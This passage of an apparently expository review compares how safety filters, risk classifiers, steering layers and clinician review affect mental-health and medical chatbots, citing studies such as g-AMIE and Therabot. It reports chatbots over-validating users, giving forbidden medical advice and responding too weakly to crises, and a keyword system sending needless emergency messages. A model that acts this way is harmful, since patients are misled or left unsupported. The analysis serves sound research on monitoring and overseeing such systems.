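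MITI is an established scale, and the judge applied it fairly well. The judge clearly separated 155 good counselling sessions from 104 poor ones. On a sample of 50 sessions, its four overall ratings correlated at 0.71 to 0.78 with those of a clinician on the team. Experts who assessed the simulated conversations also supported the main findings, with some reservations.

Testing whether replies break a particular rule means scoring them against that rule, even if the filter uses it too. The result is much more convincing when clinicians do the scoring without knowing which replies the filter has changed, and when they also rate something the rules leave out, such as whether the reply is useful.

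### A clinician compares drafts with rewrites

Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) come closer to that standard in *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*. They trained a judge model to rate replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including safety, empathy and guidance. A critic then lists the problems, a coach suggests improvements, and a small Llama model rewrites the reply. The system repeats this for up to eight rounds and keeps the best version. A licensed clinician rated 267 drafts and their final versions without knowing which were which.

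The average rating rose from 4.26 to 4.69. Helpfulness improved the most, by 0.73 points. When the clinician had rated a draft 3 or lower on some quality, the final version scored above 3 in 94% of cases, but in only 76% for guidance. The 94% figure is one of the few direct measurements of the repair step, and it is close to the 90% repair rate assumed in the previous section's example. But it is based on quality ratings, and a reply can improve from 3 to 4 while still breaking a clinical rule.

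The safety results are harder to interpret because the reported numbers contradict each other. The average safety rating barely changed, from 4.95 to 4.98. Rahman and colleagues say this is because most drafts were already safe, and that the system repaired every unsafe one. They report that 10.1% of the 267 drafts scored 3 or less for safety, and that these averaged 1.74. But then the average for all drafts would have been at most 4.67, even if every other draft had scored a perfect 5. If the average of 4.95 is correct, only about four drafts can have been that unsafe. The claim that the system repairs unsafe replies therefore rests on at most 27 cases, and possibly on four.

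Some of the measured improvement in low-rated drafts would have occurred without any rewriting, because a clinician who rates a draft unusually harshly will tend to rate it less harshly the next time. The researchers could have measured this effect by including some unchanged drafts among the supposed rewrites. They did test whether the judge's ratings helped the rewriting. Without those ratings, the improvement was 0.21 points smaller, although GPT-4o supplied the scores for that comparison.

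The coach suggests changes for any quality rated below 5, so the system would revise many replies that a filter would leave alone. Replies that started with high ratings also improved on average, which is weak evidence that revision doesn't spoil good replies. But the researchers had selected these 267 cases from 1,000 because the initial replies were poor, so the results don't show what would happen to typical replies.

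### What better instructions achieve first

A filter can look effective because the chatbot behind it had poor instructions. *CareGuardAI* helps address this problem by separately measuring a step that comes before drafting. In that step, a small model sorts the patient's question into a risk category and can ask multiple-choice questions about things like pregnancy or symptom severity. It then gives the drafting model specific instructions, such as not to prescribe.

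On 466 questions chosen to provoke unsafe answers, these instructions cut the share of replies with a safety violation from 19.7% to 2.8%. Among requests for a prescription, the category closest to the sertraline question, violations fell from 57.7% to 11.3%. Across the three benchmarks, the evaluators' checks led the system to revise at most 1.1% of its replies and block at most 1.3%. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to have come before the post-generation check.

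Nasarian and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the MedHallu questions. Without the tailored instructions, the evaluators blocked 61% of replies and revised none, so most patients would have received a refusal. The other results are difficult to explain. Removing the check on clinical risk increased the share of revised replies from 0.5% to 60.5%. The full system also includes the check that remained, so it should have revised at least as many replies. Something else must have differed between the versions, so the comparison is weak evidence of what each check contributes.

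A general prompt can also help a great deal. *SAFE-Teen* compared 18 chatbots with and without a system prompt about supporting teenagers, in 32,555 simulated conversations. The prompt reduced the failure rate on the safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%. A prompt adds almost no delay and can't block a good reply by mistake. But failures were still common, so a filter could have reduced them much further.

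Developers should therefore compare a filtered chatbot with an unfiltered version that has the best instructions they can give it. Waaler and colleagues partly did this by keeping the rules in the prompt throughout. They did not test whether repeating the rules before each reply would have worked as well, which would take much less computation than the filter's up to seven extra calls to a model.

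### What none of these tests measured

Four of the five tests used chatbots built on GPT-4, GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 8B, which date from 2023 or 2024. The abstract of the fifth, *RAVR-S*, does not name its model. Current models follow instructions better, so the same filters would have fewer violations to catch but would raise nearly as many false alarms, as in the first section's example. An on/off test with a current model could show that a filter that helped GPT-4 now does more harm than good.

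None of the tests followed individual drafts through the whole process. To do that, researchers would record every draft, the checker's verdict and the reply the user saw, then have clinicians assess both the draft and the reply. One set of conversations would then give the sensitivity, false-alarm rate, repair rate and spoilage rate. Rahman and colleagues provide before-and-after ratings but no verdicts on specific rules. Waaler and colleagues rated only the replies that reached the simulated user, so when a filtered reply was acceptable, the filter may have repaired it or the draft may already have been fine.

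The simulated users also couldn't lose trust after a needless warning, give up during a long wait or follow bad advice. *CareGuardAI* took about 14 seconds per question, a delay that doesn't affect benchmark results. Another on/off experiment, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), had annotators judge whether a safety layer made chatbots escalate more appropriately, but it also measured replies rather than patient outcomes.

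Data from real use don't automatically show what a filter contributes. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audits 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot and also compares models on safety benchmarks, but it notes that those benchmark comparisons don't isolate the effect of a product's safety layers. A developer with that much traffic could learn more by saving the drafts its filter changes and asking clinicians, without telling them which is which, whether they would rather have sent the draft or the replacement. This wouldn't require switching the filter off for patients at risk.

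## Risk that builds up over a conversation

Most of the filters described so far check one reply at a time, but a conversation can go badly wrong even if every reply is acceptable.

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that he has given his guitar to his nephew, and it replies, "That was generous." A few messages later, he says his sister has agreed to take his dog, and the chatbot answers, "It must be a relief to have that settled." Then he writes that he feels calm for the first time in months, and the chatbot replies, "I'm really glad. You deserve some peace."

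No single message mentions suicide, so none of these replies breaks a rule about doses, diagnosis or crisis numbers. Together, though, the messages would lead many clinicians to ask about suicide, because people who have decided to end their lives sometimes give away valued possessions and then seem calmer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their checker, which processes one exchange at a time, could record a definite but wrong fact in a case like this.

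Sometimes the chatbot's replies create the problem. For example, a socially anxious patient might ask whether a colleague seemed annoyed with them. "She was probably just busy" is a sensible answer the first time, but by the tenth it may be reinforcing a habit of seeking reassurance that the treatment is meant to reduce. Brown University's *New study* (2025) reports that licensed psychologists who reviewed simulated chats found that chatbots validated users' beliefs too much. This fault probably does more harm the more often it recurs.

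A chatbot can also lose track of where the patient is in treatment. Zhao, Clover and Li (2026), in *From Stateless to Situated*, call this "stateless drift" and say it happens because models keep no separate, updated record of the patient's situation. Such a model may keep offering sympathy without moving the treatment forward. If prompted to move forward, it may do so before the patient is ready.

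A developer could show the checker the whole conversation, but the judges in the exposure-therapy study had the context and didn't always use it. Rejecting a bad draft also doesn't ensure that the next one will be what the patient needs. The man who gave away his guitar needs the chatbot to ask about suicide, but a new draft might congratulate him in different words. Several research teams have therefore tried to detect risk as it develops and tell the model how to respond before it writes anything.

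### Steering the next reply

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer of this kind. A small classifier processes each user message together with the whole preceding conversation, and labels the message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The team tuned the classifier to miss as few risky messages as possible, even though this caused some false alarms. A larger model, GPT-5-chat, then reviews each flagged message. This "pass-gate" dismisses flags on figures of speech, academic discussion of violence, and accounts of past events that show no sign of current risk.

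If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the software adds clinical instructions to the chatbot's prompt, a step the researchers call protocol injection. Under the self-harm instructions, the chatbot should acknowledge what the user has disclosed, express concern openly, recommend a crisis service if the danger is imminent, and then continue the conversation. If the signs are ambiguous, it should ask a clarifying question first. The software tracks the situation so that the guidance persists over later turns.

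Protocol injection steers the next reply but does not check it. If the model does not follow the instructions, or follows them badly, the patient still sees the reply.

The pass-gate works like the second judge in the earlier example, which reviewed the first judge's flags. On a public set of single messages, it cut the false-alarm rate from 10.0% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. On a set of Reddit posts about mental health, it cut the false-alarm rate less, from 7.5% to 5.9%.

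Other systems respond to risk without steering the model. Ash, the mental health chatbot in *Beyond Simulations*, has a separate classifier that monitors the user's text and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. The classifier has no access to the chatbot's replies and doesn't change them. *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* (2026) describes a system that bypasses the language model when it detects a crisis and sends a prewritten message. Without this step, the average safety score from a judge model fell from 4.61 to 3.72 out of 5. But the system relies partly on keywords, and it sent an emergency message to someone who had written that they often thought about death but did not want to die. A mistake like that would probably do less harm with protocol injection, because the model could still respond to what the person had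 said.

### Two versions of the same conversation

To test their layer, Areias and colleagues created 200 patient profiles from real accounts of mental health problems, divided about equally between safe situations, self-harm and harm to others. A language model played each patient in conversations with two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and the open model Qwen3.5-27B.

Each conversation ran with the layer on until the layer first confirmed a risk. The researchers then continued it in two ways, once with the protocol and once as if the layer had never existed. Both versions had the same history up to that point, so comparing them is fairer than comparing separate conversations. If the layer never confirmed a risk, the two versions were identical and the researchers kept one copy. This left 662 transcripts.

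Five licensed psychologists from outside the company behind the study marked the risky messages, and at least three rated each patient's conversations. If a conversation contained risk, they also rated how the chatbot handled it. They rated a response as "proper escalation" if it was clear, proportionate to the risk, and included suitable resources and follow-up. The psychologists did not know that the study compared two conditions, and they never rated the two versions of a conversation one after the other.

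The table gives the estimated probability of each rating. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Rating | GPT-5-chat, layer off | GPT-5-chat, layer on | Qwen3.5-27B, layer off | Qwen3.5-27B, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% (27.9–85.9) | 88.5% (68.6–96.7) | 28.3% (14.0–44.7) | 87.5% (66.0–96.0) |
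| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Excessive | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| No meaningful response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Proper escalation rose by 25.6 percentage points for GPT-5-chat (interval 7.2 to 50.0) and by 59.2 points for Qwen (39.3 to 73.5). The size of the benefit is uncertain, especially for GPT-5-chat, but both intervals are above zero. Even without the layer, the chatbots rarely ignored a risk altogether. When they failed, it was usually because their response was too weak, a problem that written instructions are well suited to fixing. For example, they listed general resources when the user needed a direct recommendation, or returned too soon to ordinary conversation.

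The psychologists saw no clear loss of rapport between users and the chatbots. The estimated chance that a response completely preserved rapport rose from 5.6% to 10.9% for Qwen and did not clearly change for GPT-5-chat. But the psychologists agreed only weakly with each other about rapport, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.30. Their agreement about escalation was better, at 0.43, but still modest.

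Some of the gain may come from overlap between the protocol and the rating scale. The protocol requires the model to provide suitable crisis resources and stay with the safety issue, and replies that do both score higher on the scale. This is less worrying than a filter scoring itself, because psychologists gave the ratings and the behaviour is clinically desirable. The study also compared the layer with chatbots that had no safety protocol, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement a developer could get by putting the same protocol permanently in the system prompt.

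Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which funded the study, and the tenth received an honorarium as a scientific adviser. The company has a stake in the result because it develops such systems, including a related set of classifiers described in its announcement, *MindGuard*. Other researchers can re-rate the conversations, which are public, but can't easily rerun the layer because its code isn't public.

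### Why detection comes late

The layer detected risk at some point in 92% of the conversations that contained risk (interval 89% to 95%), but it flagged only 57% of the individual messages that at least one psychologist had marked as risky (interval 53% to 61%).

The figures differ because the layer usually has several chances to detect the risk in a risky conversation. If a patient sends three risky messages and the layer has an independent 57% chance of flagging each one, it will flag at least one 92% of the time (1 − 0.43³). Conversation-level sensitivity is the right measure if a human will review the transcript afterwards. Message-level sensitivity also matters for a patient waiting for an answer, because the chatbot replies without the protocol until the layer first detects the risk.

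Areias and colleagues compared the layer's first detection with the first message that any psychologist marked as risky.

| First detection by the layer | Conversations (of 264) |
|---|---|
| Earlier than the psychologists | 5 (1.9%) |
| On the same turn | 146 (55.3%) |
| One turn later | 37 (14.0%) |
| Two or more turns later | 55 (20.8%) |
| Never | 21 (8.0%) |

In about a third of risky conversations, the patient received at least one reply without guidance before the layer detected the risk. For the man with the guitar, a delay of one turn could mean reading "You deserve some peace" instead of a question about suicide.

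However, this standard is strict because one cautious psychologist could set the starting point. The psychologists themselves often disagreed about timing. When more than one of them identified risk in a conversation, they chose the same turn 61.3% of the time and were more than one turn apart 25.4% of the time. Some of the layer's delay therefore reflects uncertainty about when worrying hints become a risk.

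Detection was not noticeably worse in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in those of up to 10. Only 47 conversations were longer, too few to show how well detection works beyond 18 turns. The layer starts afresh with each conversation, so it would miss a decline spread over several weeks of separate chats.

### False alarms in safe conversations

The layer also activated in about 15% of the conversations that the psychologists considered safe. Areias and colleagues rated how risk was handled only in conversations that contained risk, so they did not measure the effects of these false alarms. The low rate of excessive responses in the table does not include them. A needless question about suicide might do little harm, or it might make a patient feel misunderstood and share less.

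False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where fewer conversations would be risky than the roughly two-thirds in the test. If 50 in 1,000 were risky, the layer would detect 46 of them and activate wrongly in about 143 of the other 950, so only about a quarter of its activations would be correct. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because the safe test conversations were also about mental health problems and some probably resembled crises. It could also be higher, because the layer activated in about 30% of safe conversations when the researchers counted a message as risky only if most of the psychologists agreed.

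*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on false alarms for individual messages. Its classifiers assess only the user's messages, using the conversation so far as context, and the safety layer's classifier was built with the same method. Ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the resulting messages. Only 3.7% of these were risky, but a quarter of the conversations contained at least one risky message.

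When set to catch 90% of risky messages, the larger MindGuard classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe ones, compared with 6.6% for Llama Guard 3 8B, the best general-purpose classifier tested. If risky messages were as common as in the test, about 53% of MindGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 34% of Llama Guard's.

If errors were independent, even a false alarm rate of 3.1% per message would mean a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a safe conversation of 17 user messages, the average length in the test. The chance would be lower if errors clustered in certain conversations, but a confirmation step like the pass-gate is still especially useful here.

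Farinhas and colleagues also tested what happened when a flag triggered a safety instruction to the chatbot. A simulated patient began with ordinary topics and then revealed a crisis at a preset point. With the chatbot GLM-4.6, the smaller MindGuard classifier cut the share of crises that the system failed to address from 25.1% to 7.6%. Harmful engagement, such as normalising dangerous behaviour, fell from 13.7% to 3.3%. But GLM-4.6 also scored the results and had labelled the classifier's training data, so the classifier may have learned GLM-4.6's criteria for risk. The test also used a sudden disclosure, which is easier to detect than one made in pieces. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers may miss patterns that emerge gradually.

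### Steering without waiting for a crisis

Both classifiers check for signs that someone may come to harm. They would not flag a patient's tenth request for reassurance, because the message contains no such sign.

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoGuard, which advises the chatbot after every three turns, whether or not it has detected a crisis. One component assesses the user's emotions, another looks for distorted thinking, a third suggests how to guide the conversation, and a fourth combines their findings into the advice. These reviews could catch repeated reassurance or growing isolation, but a harmful exchange could run for up to three turns before the next review.

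The team tested EmoGuard on role-playing characters from the platform Character.AI, including a domineering chief executive and a man possessed by a demon. GPT-4o played patients with depression and filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, before and after each conversation. The team counted a rise of five points or more as clinically meaningful. With EmoGuard, the share of conversations ending in such a rise fell from 9.4% to 0% for the executive and from 4.2% to 0% for the demon.

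These results are much weaker evidence than the psychologists' ratings in the study by Areias and colleagues. Elsewhere, Qiu and colleagues give the starting rates for the same two settings as 29.2% and 8.3%, without explaining the difference. The samples were also small. In the first experiment, each character had 24 conversations with depressed patients, so 4.2% is one conversation. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, so a score that a language model produces after a ten-round chat may be a poor guide to how a person would fare. The experiment was at least designed to measure harm to the patient, unlike most tests of filters.

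Zhao and colleagues designed their system, LEKIA, to prevent drift. It keeps a written record of the patient's situation and divides a course of CBT into assessment, education, intervention and homework. It moves to the next stage only when there is evidence that the current one is complete and the patient seems willing. If the patient hesitates, the system waits at least three turns before asking again. In simulated conversations, LEKIA completed the deeper stages of the intervention about 31 percentage points more often than chatbots that relied on prompts alone.

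LEKIA's record can be slightly out of date because the system updates it in the background and drafts each reply from the previous version plus the latest messages. Updating the record before each reply would have taken about 18 seconds. The researchers argue that a patient's state usually changes gradually. That assumption is reasonable for deciding when to start homework, but risky when a patient suddenly discloses suicidal thoughts, which the system needs a faster way to handle.

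### Rules over a sequence of turns

A post-generation check can also take account of earlier turns if its rules refer to them. TemporalGuard, a monitor that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this. It converts each message into simple true-or-false statements and tests rules over the resulting sequence, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these rules cover the conversation up to the moment when the monitor applies them. The monitor can therefore work during the conversation.

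The rules use past-time temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "since" and "at every earlier point". For example, a developer could define:

- *sign*: the patient's message contains a possible warning sign.
- *asked*: the chatbot asks the patient about suicide.
- *routine*: the draft is an ordinary supportive reply.

A rule for the man with the guitar could then be:

routine → (no sign since asked) or (no sign at any earlier point)

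Under this rule, the chatbot may send an ordinary reply only if there has been no warning sign or it has asked about suicide since the last one. As written, the chatbot would have to ask as soon as the man gave away his guitar, which would be excessive. A better version would require the question only after two or three different signs. The monitor would then hold back "You deserve some peace" even though the sentence breaks no rule on its own.

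A similar rule could limit how often the chatbot reassures a patient about the same worry. Fixed limits are fairly easy to express in this logic, but rates are harder. For example, *SoK* notes that a maximum false-alarm rate over a moving window needs a more complex encoding or a different logic that handles numbers.

Yampaka and colleagues, also in 2026, apply a related method, model checking, to mental health conversations. Model checking searches a simplified model of a system for any state or path that breaks a requirement. According to Lyu and colleagues, Yampaka's team represents a conversation as a finite sequence of states and tests it against safety requirements derived from experts' classifications of risk. This could show, for instance, that a chatbot's design allows it to go from "possible crisis" back to small talk without asking a safety question.

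*Do You Understand How I Feel?* (2026) builds a probabilistic model of therapy sessions from features of the dialogue. It uses the model to estimate how likely a session is to meet empathy requirements and to find strategies that make this more likely. The results are preliminary, but they show how the same model can be used both to check a conversation and to steer it.

Like the rule-based checker that Lyu and colleagues built, all these methods depend on getting the facts about each message right. If software wrongly detects a warning sign in 2% of messages, a conversation of 30 messages has a 45% chance of containing at least one false sign, assuming independent errors. In a checker without memory, a false sign would affect only one decision, but a monitor that remembers it might act on it for the rest of the conversation. Developers therefore need to decide when a remembered fact should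 expire, for example after the patient has answered a direct question about it.

### What a check adds after steering

None of these teams compared steering with a post-generation check over whole conversations, or tested the two together. The nearest evidence is from CareGuardAI, the question-answering system in the previous section. Its tailored instructions prevented most violations in the drafts, and its later checks changed or blocked very few replies. But it answered only single questions, so we can't tell from its results what happens when risk builds up over a conversation.

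The results for Qwen give a rough idea of what combining steering with a checker might achieve. Without steering, 71.7% of its responses to risk fell short of proper escalation, compared with 12.5% with steering. Suppose a checker with 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate then judged each response, and every correction worked.

| Method | Improper responses that remain | Proper responses wrongly flagged (share of all responses) |
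|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 12.5% | None |
| Check only | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Steering and check | 1.9% | 8.8% |

On these assumptions, either method alone leaves about one response in nine improper, and the combination leaves about one in 50. Steering would also cut the share of responses the checker flags for correction from 64% to about 19%. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be false alarms, though, which favours a mild correction such as adding a crisis number.

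The 1.9% figure is probably optimistic, because the responses that remain improper after steering may be the difficult ones, where the patient only hinted at the risk or the right response was debatable. A checker that uses the same classifier to find risk would miss the same hints. It would help most when the layer recognised the risk but the model did not follow the protocol. The checker could then look for the crisis number or safety question that the protocol required. Judges in the VERA-MH study detected this kind of omission fairly well.

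A post-generation check can also catch a harmful answer to a message that never triggers the protocol, such as the comforting reply to the patient who wants to skip the party. If the system kept a fuller patient record than RAVR-S does, including planned exercises and any already skipped, it could supply this information to the model before it drafts a reply and to the checker afterwards. An error in the record would then affect both the draft and the check.

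## Filters combined with a clinician's review

A clinician who reads the chatbot's replies may catch some of the violations that automatic checks miss. How much harm this prevents depends partly on when the clinician reads them. Developers have tried having clinicians approve replies before they are sent, review them soon afterward, or review only the conversations that software flags.

| Supervision | What the clinician can prevent | What the clinician can only follow up |
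|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Any violation they notice | Violations they approve by mistake |
| Review soon after sending | Later harm from the reply, and repeats of the same fault | A reply the patient has already read |
| Review of flagged conversations | Further harm in those conversations | Flagged replies that have already gone out |

A clinician who sees only flagged conversations can't catch violations that the filter misses. If the software holds each flagged draft until the clinician has read it, the clinician can keep a violation from reaching the patient, but the patient has to wait longer for a reply.

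If a reply tells a patient "You can restart sertraline at 100 mg a day" and a clinician corrects it two hours later, the patient may already have taken the tablet. If a reply gives bad advice about going to a party that was that week's exposure exercise, a correction the next morning comes too late, although the therapist can plan another exercise. Approval before sending could prevent both errors, but a patient deciding whether to go to the party can't wait until the next day for a reply.

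Some delay in replying may do no harm. Dominic Candido, a psychologist in New Hampshire, told Valley News (2026) that he takes emergency calls between appointments but not ordinary questions, because constant access could make people dependent on it.

### A physician who approves the diagnosis and plan

Google's g-AMIE avoids most of the waiting by separating the conversation from the advice. It interviews patients about their symptoms without telling them what might be wrong or what to do, and a physician approves the diagnosis and treatment plan later (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*).

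g-AMIE must not give "individualised medical advice", which means a diagnosis specific to the patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a medicine, test or lifestyle change. The model conducting the interview is instructed to follow this rule, but Vedadi and colleagues considered instructions insufficient because worried patients press for answers and a model trained to be helpful may give them. A guardrail agent, which runs on the same older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, therefore screens every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects advice, it revises the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to keep the wait short.

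The interview has three phases. g-AMIE first takes a full history. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, asks them to correct any mistakes and invites questions.

After the interview, another component writes a clinical note and a draft message explaining the proposed diagnosis and next steps. The physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. No clinician approves the replies during the interview, so the guardrail agent is the only check on them.

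This division suits a medical interview, where the questions come before the advice. If a patient asked about restarting sertraline, g-AMIE could decline to recommend a dose and leave the answer to the physician. Postponing advice would be much harder in a therapy chatbot, because helping the patient decide about the party is part of the treatment.

### How well g-AMIE kept to its rule

To test the guardrail agent as a classifier, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 conversations with an earlier version of AMIE. Agreement among the three was 80%, so it was not always clear where the rule applied. The team took its reference labels from the two students who agreed most often. With 11 labelled examples in its prompt, the model matched the reference labels on 95.96% of the remaining turns.

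That figure is probably a little optimistic, because the team tuned the prompt on the same conversations. It is also a poor measure of sensitivity, because a checker can score well just by passing the turns that contain no advice.

The main test used 60 scenarios with trained patient actors. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once each with g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE. The actors knew not to expect a diagnosis, but their scripts included instructions to raise concerns and ask questions anyway.

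| Interviewer | Consultations free of individualised advice | Consultations that definitely contained it |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 90.0% | 0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 5% |
| Early-career physicians | 71.7% | 15% |

g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants differed by a single consultation (54 of 60 against 55). g-AMIE's lapses were mild. In one borderline case, it told a patient that a more detailed log of their blood pressure readings would be helpful. An early-career physician, by contrast, told a pregnant patient taking epilepsy medicine that blood tests were on the way and that it was important to adjust the dose. But only one evaluator judged each consultation, and the students' disagreements suggest that another might have counted differently.

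Physicians normally give advice during a consultation, and those in the study had no training in withholding it, so their lower score doesn't mean that they are less safe than g-AMIE. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the comparison to judge how clinicians perform in practice.

It is also unclear how much the guardrail agent contributed to the 90.0%, because the study did not test g-AMIE without it and the paper doesn't report how many replies it revised. If the interviewing model's instructions alone would have kept 88% of consultations free of advice, the agent added only 2 percentage points, but if they would have kept 50% free, it added 40.

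The guardrail agent also checks only for advice, so it can't detect when g-AMIE fails to ask a question it should have asked. Each scenario came with ten warning signs that an examiner would want the interviewer to ask about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Good clinicians wouldn't ask about all ten, but an omission can matter. Near the end of one interview, a patient with stomach pain said she had twice vomited something resembling coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding. g-AMIE had not asked about this. She mentioned it because g-AMIE had summarised the conversation and asked whether anything was missing, which a filter on individual replies could not have done.

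### What the physicians' edits changed

Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing who had conducted each interview. They were asked to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. They sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. The share was the same for messages drafted by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for those drafted by early-career physicians.

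Across all the interviewers, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed, most often the treatment plan. But when independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing, the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The edits improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 20% of scenarios for the early-career physicians and about 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The raters also thought that the reviewer had edited g-AMIE's message to the patient inappropriately in 43.3% of cases.

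One likely reason is that g-AMIE's diagnoses left little to improve. In an automated comparison, its leading diagnosis matched the scenario's answer 81.7% of the time, and its full list included that answer 91.7% of the time. Changes to a note that good are more likely to hurt it. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean, since unusually high ratings tend to fall on a second rating whatever happens in between.

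The raters and reviewers may also have wanted different things from a note. g-AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasoning behind the list of diagnoses. A rater who valued that reasoning would give the edited version a lower score.

Some edits did correct errors. About 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes contained details that did not match the conversation, similar to the rate in clinicians' own notes. In one case, the note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so understated the likelihood of an inflamed gallbladder. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes and that edits improved the follow-up recommendations. Physicians seem to have been better at checking the note against the transcript than at improving the diagnosis.

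Review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. In interviews, reviewers still described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because the same text had to serve the patient, other clinicians and billing. Passing a case to a clinician is also of limited use if the clinician has no good way to act on it. Reviewers wanted more choices than sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as phoning the patient or arranging emergency care.

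### Reading every reply after it is sent

Mo, a medical chatbot from the French health company Alan, replies to patients without waiting for a physician's review. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. The service excludes high-risk conversations. Fifteen minutes is soon enough to correct most advice about a medicine, but a patient in crisis might read several bad replies in that time.

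Therabot, a mental health chatbot from Dartmouth College, had similar supervision in a trial with people who had clinically significant symptoms. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that supervision was needed because "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back".

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) gave 106 adults access to the chatbot Therabot for eight weeks, while 104 others were put on a waiting list. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff reviewed all of Therabot's replies after they were sent. If a reply was inappropriate, the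 staff contacted the participant to correct it.

Hepburn describes in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* how a separate classifier checked conversations with Therabot for signs of crisis. When it detected one, a flashing button offered a direct connection to 911, the 988 crisis line or a text service, and a member of the care team called or texted the participant. Therabot continued the conversation in the meantime, even if the participant refused other help. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who developed Therabot with Heinz, told Hepburn that shutting down the conversation could have serious consequences. The classifier sometimes flagged people who were discussing death without intending to act, and such false alarms are easier to tolerate when the conversation continues.

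During the trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

The 15 safety interventions mostly reflect what participants disclosed, so they are not a count of the chatbot's errors. The total doesn't separate cases the classifier detected from any that staff found by reading. A future trial could record whether the classifier or staff detected each case first, which would show how many crises the classifier missed.

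The 13 corrections are more informative about replies. Each involved something that had already reached a participant, despite Therabot's training on expert-selected conversations and its crisis classifier. A crisis classifier would not be expected to stop a reply that gives medical advice, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 13 a filter with a rule against such advice would have caught. The count may also omit subtler faults that staff might not have considered inappropriate, such as encouragement to avoid a feared situation.

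Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,000 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. If every correction involved a different person, about one participant in eight received a reply that needed correcting. Both figures are minimums because they include only the errors staff noticed.

Reading every reply also takes a lot of time. At ten seconds each, 27,000 replies to a little over 100 people would take about 75 hours to read. For a million equally active users, it would take more than 700,000 hours. Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies as of August 2026.

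### Reading only what the software flags

Reviewing only flagged conversations takes far less time. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot at Spring Health, whose staff ran the VERA-MH study. The chatbot offered general emotional support to 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression. A classifier checked their messages for signs of harm to themselves, to others or from others. Each alert went to a clinician, who read the transcript within two hours and decided whether to phone the participant.

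Ten participants (8%) triggered one alert each. Five alerts concerned harm to self, two harm to others and three harm from others. The clinicians decided that none warranted a phone call. The messages that triggered the self-harm alerts mentioned death in other contexts, such as panic attacks or the loss of a relative, or risk factors such as feeling like a burden, but none mentioned suicidal thoughts.

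Participants exchanged messages with the chatbot a median of 157 times, so ten alerts across 125 people was very manageable. The classifier produced few false alarms even though the team had set it to be highly sensitive.

But the pilot can't show whether the classifier would catch a real crisis, because there may not have been any. The researchers excluded people who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, people with serious mental illness and people already in therapy. Only 184 of the 3,406 people who completed the screening were eligible, although many of the others lived in the wrong state or had symptoms too mild to qualify. A service open to the public would attract some of the people the researchers excluded, so there would be more alerts, and missing one would do more harm.

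The classifier also checked participants' messages, not the chatbot's replies. A participant who wrote "I'm dreading this party" would not trigger an alert, so no clinician would see the chatbot's advice to stay at home.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes another pilot, in which therapists could monitor students' conversations with a CBT chatbot. The system was designed to alert them if the chatbot's own replies contained potentially harmful content, but it sent no alerts. The replies may have been harmless, or the software may have missed harmful ones. Someone would have to read a sample of the conversations to find out.

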